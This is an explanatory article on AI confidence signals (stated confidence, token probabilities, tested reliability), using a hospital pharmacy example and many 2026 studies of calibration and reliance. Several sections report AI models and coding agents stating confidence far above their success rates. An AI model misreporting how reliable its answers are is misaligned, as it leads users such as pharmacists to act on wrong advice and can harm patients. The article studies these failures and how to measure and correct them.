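# Should users rely on an AI's verbal confidence or its behavioural reliability?

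## What verbal confidence, token probability and behavioural reliability are

A hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The assistant says yes and adds that it is 95% sure. The pharmacist can act on the answer or spend several minutes checking a drug reference. If the 95% is accurate, checking answers like this one will reveal an error about one time in twenty. If the number is only a habit of phrasing, it gives the pharmacist no information about whether the answer is right.

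These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from text and write their answers piece by piece. People can use verbal confidence, token probability or behavioural reliability to decide whether to believe an answer.

*Verbal confidence* is the level of certainty stated in a model's answer, as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("probably"), so the user can see it. Developers can also instruct the model to state it, and the wording of that instruction affects the number it gives.

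*Token probability* is a by-product of the way a model writes. The model builds text from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer})=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_n$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *q* is the probability the model gave to one of them, given the question and the preceding tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a product of 0.684. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, whatever its quality, so researchers often take the *n*-th root, which is 0.88 in this example. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note that token probability is the only confidence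 signal a model produces simply by generating text, whereas the others have to be elicited or interpreted.

Users normally don't see token probabilities. A developer can request them through the provider's programming interface if the provider allows it, but several providers no longer do for their newer models. Under OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request whenever the model reasons at length before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface for calling Claude models with OpenAI's software ignores the request. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt reported getting no token probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them. A hospital that builds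 on one of these models may be unable to get token probabilities.

*Behavioural reliability* is how often a system is right on a given kind of task, and how stable its answers are, when someone tests it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and applies it to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. It measures whether an agent gets the same result on a repeat run, whether it still works when requests are reworded or tools fail, whether its confidence matches its success rate, and how much damage its failures do. Average accuracy leaves out most of this. For example, two systems may each fail 15% of the time, but one fails on the same identifiable tasks every time, which users can learn to avoid, while the other fails at random.

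Only someone who keeps a record of cases in which the AI's answers were scored can observe its behavioural reliability. In a hospital, that means the pharmacy department or its software supplier. Developers' published documents are unlikely to help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none reported whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

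The word "behavioural" has other uses in this literature. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense apply it to hedging, refusing and expressing doubt, which users can see in the text of a single answer without a record of scored cases.

### One answer and the system in general

Verbal confidence and token probability apply to a particular answer, while a track record applies to the whole system. A track record is the share of past answers to similar questions that someone checked and found right. If 85% of past answers were right, the pharmacist's starting estimate for each new answer is 85%. The record is good evidence for deciding whether to adopt or drop the assistant, but it can't by itself show which of this afternoon's answers is wrong. Separate records for, say, blood thinners and antibiotics would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be the same for every answer about blood thinners.

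Run-to-run consistency falls between the two. The developer can score a question by putting it to the model ten times and counting how often the answers agree. This score can mislead because a model can repeat the same mistake. Rabanser and colleagues compute consistency of outcome as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, so an agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect score of 1.

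The pharmacist wants a confidence score for this answer, produced by a method that has already been tested on many other answers. Answers marked right or wrong make that test possible, because they show how often the AI was right when it said it was "95% sure".

### Two hundred scored answers

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has kept 200 of the assistant's answers about drug interactions, and its pharmacists have scored each one as right or wrong.

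| The assistant's statement | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95% sure" | 150 | 135 | 15 | 90% |
| "75% sure" | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| All answers | 200 | 170 | 30 | 85% |

(Real shares from samples of this size would carry a margin of error, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)

A confidence score is well *calibrated* when it matches how often the answers are right, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The assistant comes close, but it is five points too confident in both rows.

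*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sums up such gaps. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and share right in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

$$\text{ECE}=\frac{150}{200}\,|0.90-0.95|+\frac{50}{200}\,|0.70-0.75|=0.0375+0.0125=0.05$$

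An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero would be perfect. The choice of bins is obvious when there are only two stated values, but when scores spread over the whole scale, the analyst can choose the bin edges, and that choice affects the ECE. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10 for the same score on the same 842 questions.

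*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures *discrimination*: how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 170 right and 30 wrong answers make 5,100 possible pairs:

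- In 135 × 15 = 2,025 pairs the right answer says 95% and the wrong one 75%. The bet wins.
- In 35 × 15 = 525 pairs the right answer says 75% and the wrong one 95%. The bet loses.
- In the remaining 2,550 pairs both answers state the same number. Each of these ties counts as half a win, which adds 1,275.

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{2{,}025+1{,}275}{5{,}100}\approx 0.65$$

Anyone computing AUROC on verbal confidence needs to give ties half credit, because verbal confidence tends to come in a few round numbers and ties are common. The formulas printed by Rabanser and colleagues, and by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, count only strict wins. Applied literally to these 200 answers, they give 2,025 ÷ 5,100, or about 0.40, which would make the assistant's confidence worse than a coin flip.

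The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

| Answers | Squared distance for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 135 right at 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | 0.3375 |
| 15 wrong at 95% | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 | 13.5375 |
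| 35 right at 75% | (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 | 2.1875 |
| 15 wrong at 75% | (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 | 8.4375 |

The total is 24.5, and dividing it by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.1225. More than half of the total comes from the 15 wrong answers given at 95% confidence. The Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, and a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

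### Nearly calibrated, and still poor at finding errors

Even with a low ECE of 0.05, the assistant labels half of its 30 errors "95% sure". It gives the same label to 135 right answers, so users can't tell from the label which answers are wrong.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. An assistant that always said "85% sure" would have an ECE of zero on these 200 cases. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair would be a tie, and the pharmacist would learn nothing about which answers to check. Its Brier score would be 0.1275, only slightly worse than the 0.1225 for the real labels in the example. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score because confidence scores can match accuracy on average and still fail to distinguish successes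 from failures.

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks answers, so it too can miss errors. If the assistant said "60% sure" and "40% sure" where it now says 95% and 75%, its AUROC would not change, though both numbers would be badly wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that AUROC is the less useful measure for deployment, but that seems to understate its value to the pharmacist. A hospital with scored cases can correct the numbers by showing 90% wherever the assistant says 95%, and 70% wherever it says 75%. This reduces the ECE to zero, but the same 15 errors remain in the higher-confidence group because relabelling a group cannot separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

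The Brier score responds to both properties, and statisticians split it into parts to see which is at work:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

In this formula, "reliability" means only the average squared calibration gap, which is 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, 0.1275. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall rate, which gives 0.75 × (0.90 − 0.85)² + 0.25 × (0.70 − 0.85)² = 0.0075. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is again 0.1225. Resolution is the part that helps someone choose which answers to check, and here it removes only about 6% of the uncertainty.

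Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and compared verbal confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, the models were right 28% of the time. Verbal confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, so a buyer comparing only ECE would have chosen it. But agreement among samples had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbal confidence had a low ECE because its scores stayed near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the calibrated verbal score never rose above 0.50.

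The largest of these models has seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a leading model might well rank its own answers better. But ECE has the same weakness whatever the model, because any confidence score that stays close to the overall accuracy will get a good ECE.

### Following the answer or not

A confidence score matters because of what the pharmacist does with it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. A pharmacist can distrust the assistant and still follow it on a busy night. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong answers, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct ones.

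Suppose that the pharmacists follow every "95% sure" answer and set aside every "75% sure" one. The 200 cases then fall out as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | Appropriate reliance: 135 | Overreliance: 15 |
| User does not follow | Underreliance: 35 | Appropriate reliance: 15 |

That makes 150 cases of appropriate reliance. Following all 200 answers would produce 170, along with 30 cases of overreliance. Pharmacists who never question the assistant therefore score higher on a simple count of appropriate cases, which is a good reason not to use that count alone.

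Many experiments also record what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Under a definition from Schemmer and colleagues, overreliance occurs only when someone starts out right and switches to the AI's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this definition. A pharmacist who was already wrong and whose choice the assistant confirmed does not count, though the patient gets the wrong drug either way. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the plain definition in the table and ten used Schemmer's, so two published rates of overreliance may not measure the same thing.

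Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. The example supports their objection. A pharmacist who sees only "95% sure" cannot tell the 15 wrong answers from the 135 right ones, so following all 150 may be the best decision available, yet the 15 wrong answers are counted in the table as the pharmacist's failures. Guo and colleagues instead take the cases where the person and the AI disagree, and compare how often the person goes with the AI to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. A higher rate than the ideal is overreliance and a lower one is underreliance. They separately measure what the person loses by following the AI in the wrong cases, which can happen even when the overall rate is right. This is the better way to judge how well someone used the evidence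 on the screen, but a hospital still needs the table to count how many wrong answers reached a patient.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in their consequences. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, explains that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while a worker who acts on a wrong one may give the wrong dose. The same holds for the pharmacists if they look the drugs up whenever they set an answer aside. In that case, each of their 35 cases of underreliance added some minutes of work, while any of the 15 cases of overreliance could injure someone.

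## Asking the model how sure it is

The pharmacists' assistant states its confidence as a number because its developer told it to. Otherwise it would answer in ordinary prose, perhaps with a "probably". *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lin and colleagues (2022) with early evidence that a model can state well-calibrated confidence, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) with the finding that stated confidence is often too high, though less so in more capable models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were asked for a number, it often had half the calibration error of their token probabilities. Those models are long out of date, but developers still ask in much the same ways.

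### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to request a number along with the answer. A prompt for the pharmacy assistant might read:

> Say whether these two drugs are safe to give together, and explain why in one sentence. Then rate how likely your answer is to be right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Write 100 only if you are certain, and 50 if you are as likely to be wrong as right.

The last sentence defines the numbers for the model. In their multiple-choice test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues did the same, explaining in the prompt that 25 meant a random guess among four options.

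A developer can instead wait for the answer and then ask for the number in a second request, either in the same conversation or in a new one that includes the question and answer. The second request takes extra time and money, but it can include its own instructions, such as to look for mistakes.

The model can also rate an answer that someone else supplied. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared ratings of identical answers, labelled either as the model's own or as the user's. Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave up to 26% higher confidence to answers labelled as their own. A simple remedy is for the developer to present the model's answer as the user's when asking for the rating. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. Both figures are maximums, so a typical gain will be smaller.

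Finally, the developer can rely on hedging words instead of asking for a number. Users find these natural to read, but anyone who wants to sort or score the answers has to convert the words into numbers first.

### Choosing the scale

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they mostly use a few numbers, so their answers are less precise than the scale suggests. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of the responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. Real models therefore behave much like the assistant in the example, which uses only two values.

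Dai and Wang then varied the scale. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task, using a ratio in which 1 means that no information is lost. A scale from 0 to 20 did slightly better than the usual 0 to 100 for every model. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models' numbers stayed bunched near the top.

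A model can also state its confidence in words. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compared formats in a small model, Qwen3-8B, after training it to state its confidence. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the labels "low", "medium" and "high" gave an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.64, while probabilities with two decimals gave 0.33 and 0.69. The probabilities were further from the model's actual accuracy on average, but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The better ranking matters more to a hospital that can correct the probabilities against its own scored cases.

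A supplier that changes the scale or the prompt has to score a new set of answers, because the 90% success rate for answers marked "95% sure" in the example applies only to the wording that produced it.

### How accurate the numbers were in 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to test stated confidence directly. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which one of the researchers wrote by hand and which the team keeps private so that they cannot leak into training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

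- physical puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen models answered every question three times. The researchers scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favoured models that decline the hard questions. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

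The benchmark's baseline is a Brier score of 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time. The last column below adds a second comparison, the score the model would have got by stating its overall accuracy on every question. For an accuracy of *p*, that score is *p*(1 − *p*).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its own accuracy |
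|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
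| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

(GPT-5 High, Standard and Low are one model with different amounts of reasoning.)

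Five models scored worse than the random baseline, but this is less damning than it sounds, because a random guesser is wrong so predictably that a forecast of "25%" earns a good score. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, yet its stated confidence scored better than a constant forecast equal to its average accuracy, so it carried some information. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than such a constant forecast.

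The researchers' main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly tied on the Brier score. Both scores round to 0.103, and each model's score varied between runs by more than the difference between the two models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, and Gemini was right more often. Compared with a constant forecast, Claude's stated confidence cut the score by 44% and Gemini's by 28%. Claude also had the lower ECE, 0.069 against 0.086. So the finding seems sound, and a hospital that picks the most accurate model won't necessarily get the most informative confidence.

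Newer models don't necessarily give better confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, behind two models from Google's previous generation. It mostly stated confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong. Within each generation, the larger model did better, and GPT-5 scored worst when it reasoned least.

On the unknowable questions, the better models stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that some answers were easier to guess than intended. The comparison with people is also weak, because it rests on one volunteer. None of the questions concern medicine.

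The same two leading models look much worse on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for it, calculates a calibration error from the confidence each model states. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. In Scale AI's figures for February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly and had an error of 46 points. Mistakes in the exam may account for some of that error. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect, and a wrong answer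 key makes a model look overconfident. Newer models also score far higher on the exam, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has probably narrowed.

Difficulty explains much of the difference between the two tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Kimi K2 was right only 23.3% of the time. Its ECE was 0.726, close to the 0.767 it would have got by giving 100% confidence in every answer.

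This matters for the pharmacists because their questions vary in difficulty. If the assistant's confidence barely falls on rare drug combinations, "95% sure" could be too low for common pairs and far too high for unusual ones, even if its average confidence matches its accuracy across all 200 answers. To find out, the hospital has to score easy and hard questions separately.

### Asking before, during and after a task

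The meaning of a model's stated confidence depends on when it is asked. The method in *CALIBER* collects one estimate before the model starts to reason and another after it finishes. The first can only estimate how likely the model is to solve a question like this one, while the second can take account of its reasoning and answer. An early estimate would let the pharmacy assistant send a question to a person before trying to answer it. A late estimate should be better because the model has more information.

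Asking coding agents how sure they were didn't work any better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that require changes to several files. For each attempt, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the first agent had produced a patch (its proposed change to the code). The estimating agent could read the code but not run the tests. In a final variant, it was instructed to find bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

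| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

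Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Before starting work, it gave even higher estimates, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as harder than another.

Confidence fell by about as much in attempts that went on to succeed as in those that failed, so the falling numbers in the middle rows don't show a growing awareness of failure. A supervisor who stopped every agent whose confidence dropped would stop attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

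Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell success from failure either. AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model's early estimate was 45% because it could not confirm the name of a browser setting it needed. The estimate rose to 82% after it saw the patch, but the patch failed.

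The bug-finding prompt counters this. On another task, where the patch also failed, an ordinary review gave a sensible-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding review traced the data further, found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave 25%. Across all tasks, the prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost per review.

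It is less clear that the prompt adds information. When most attempts fail, anything that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. The prompt did only this for GPT, whose estimates fell equally for good and bad patches, and a simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates brought ECE down to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell at least twice as far on bad patches as on good ones. That would be a real gain, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

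Asking several models did not protect against wrong predictions. Before starting the tasks, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of them, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The pharmacists' assistant may not be this overconfident, because a question about two drugs is a much shorter task than a software repair. Still, a supplier could easily instruct it to list the ways an answer might be wrong before rating how sure it is, and the scored cases would show whether this helped.

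### What "probably" means

Many assistants give no number for their confidence, so users can judge it only from the phrasing. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary prose, prose with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and a stated number. They scored the prose with a small model trained on people's ratings of how confident such sentences sound.

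For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, AUROC was 0.57 for ordinary prose, 0.67 when the model was told to hedge and 0.79 when it stated a number. Ordinary prose was only a little better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. Hedged prose had the lowest ECE, at 0.23, compared with 0.29 for ordinary prose and 0.33 for numbers, so its confidence matched its accuracy most closely on average. A second set of questions gave the same pattern. On SimpleQA, which has harder questions, hedged prose and numbers ranked answers equally well, but numbers had the lower ECE. Asking the model to hedge is better than leaving it to its usual style, and asking for a number is usually better still for picking out answers to check.

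A model might also use hedging words consistently, even if people read them differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each sentence containing a phrase such as "I think", they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence in it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences with "I think" to get the phrase's value.

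These values matched a model's internal confidence fairly well within one set of questions but not across sets. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within the same set and 0.26 in a different one, so "probably" may not mean the same thing in an answer about antibiotics as in one about dosage arithmetic. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had nearly the same value, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about its confidence.

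Much of the apparent consistency in how the models ordered their phrases came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged ones, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It makes sense for a pharmacist to notice whether the assistant hedged at all, and to read little into the choice between "likely" and "probably". Even the presence or absence of a hedge is only a guide to how stable the answer is.

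People bring their own meanings to these words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered people's numerical ratings of 115 phrases from psychology research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. "Toss-up" came out at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. They used these values to score the hedges of two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight tests, but GPT-4o's scores did worse than chance on one set of mathematics problems. The models often used words like "possible" when they were much less uncertain than a person using them would be, so a reader who takes such a word at face value will doubt the answer more than necessary.

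Duan and colleagues give each phrase the value that best fits how often the model's answers were right when it used that phrase, rather than a value based on its dictionary meaning. They keep the values of similar phrases close together because some phrases are too rare to estimate alone. This generally worked better than other methods that need only one answer. The method doesn't address how readers act on hedges, and better values don't help a pharmacist who sees only the original word.

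### Training models to state their confidence accurately

Prompts can only draw on what the model already does, but developers can also change the model itself. Part of the overconfidence comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge and admitting doubt earns nothing.

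Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. With *y* as the outcome (1 or 0) and *q* as the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

One might worry that a model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong and state 0% confidence, which avoids the penalty. The algebra shows why this doesn't pay. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

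$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the answer's chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate error given with 0% confidence earns nothing. With a logarithmic penalty, however, an answer with a 50% chance, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose.

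Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions that require facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. The ordinary reward produced 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37. The new reward made the model far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 62.1%. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gain was smaller. ECE averaged 0.46 with the ordinary reward, 0.40 in the untrained model and 0.21 with the new reward. AUROC was 0.50, 0.54 and 0.68 respectively. The new reward made the model's stated confidence much more useful, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a pharmacist to take the number literally.

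*On the Pitfalls* reports that, before training, the models it examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in twenty, even when they were wrong. The training algorithm can reward only responses the model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After training with the reward above, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easy one, but its confidence was only about 10 points lower.

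The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before the training with rewards begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. The training set contains equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. With CalibSFT, ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.31 to 0.18 for the reward above, and four other reward schemes reached between 0.17 and 0.19. Ranking improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.71.

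The same approach can work for agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained small agents to state, at each step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. In a simulated household, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's estimates showed from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

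Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' trained confidence tracked their accuracy. In other domains it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the rest. This may explain why such training helps only partly on unfamiliar questions, since consistent answers are often but not always right.

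It also shows where a trained model could still mislead the pharmacists. If the assistant has learned an outdated rule about a drug and applies it every time, its answers will be consistent and its confidence high. Training on scored questions about that drug could correct this, but the hospital would not yet have such questions for a newly approved drug.

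## Reading the model's token probabilities

A developer who distrusts the confidence a model states can look instead at the token probabilities it computed while writing the answer.

### From tokens to one score

At each position in the text, a model computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

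Each probability depends on everything before it: the instructions, the question and the answer so far.

Suppose the pharmacists' assistant answers a question about two drugs with "Avoid this combination". Each word is one token, and the three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Developers can combine these into one score in several ways.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
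| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) ÷ 3 | 0.73 |
| First token only | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Programming interfaces usually return the logarithm of each probability, or "logprob", because products of many small numbers are awkward for computers. The three logarithms here are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. Their sum is −1.022, and raising *e* to that power gives the product, 0.36. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens first gives the geometric mean:

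$$\text{score}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i\right)=\exp\left(\frac{-1.022}{3}\right)\approx 0.71$$

A supplier could honestly report a token probability of 36% or 90% for this answer, so a hospital needs to know which formula the supplier used.

### Why a likely sentence can be wrong

The product is the probability of one exact sentence, but the pharmacist cares about the total probability of the advice, however it is worded. In the example, the model may have given "combination" only 0.5 because it gave "pairing" 0.4. "Avoid this pairing" would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. Adding "Avoid this combination", which gives the same advice, brings the total to 0.648, and other wordings would add more.

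The problem does not arise here because the first token, "Avoid", states the whole recommendation. If the answer had begun "These drugs", the first token would not have indicated the advice.

Wording can have a large effect on token scores. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared the scores of models' own answers with those of the reference answers supplied with each question set. On questions the models got right, their own wording averaged 0.83 and the reference wording averaged 0.46.

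The geometric mean corrects for the length of a long answer, but it can hide the one token that matters. If 49 tokens of a 50-token answer have a probability of 0.98 and the number giving the dose has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.95. Instead of showing a single score for the whole answer, a display could highlight the improbable number.

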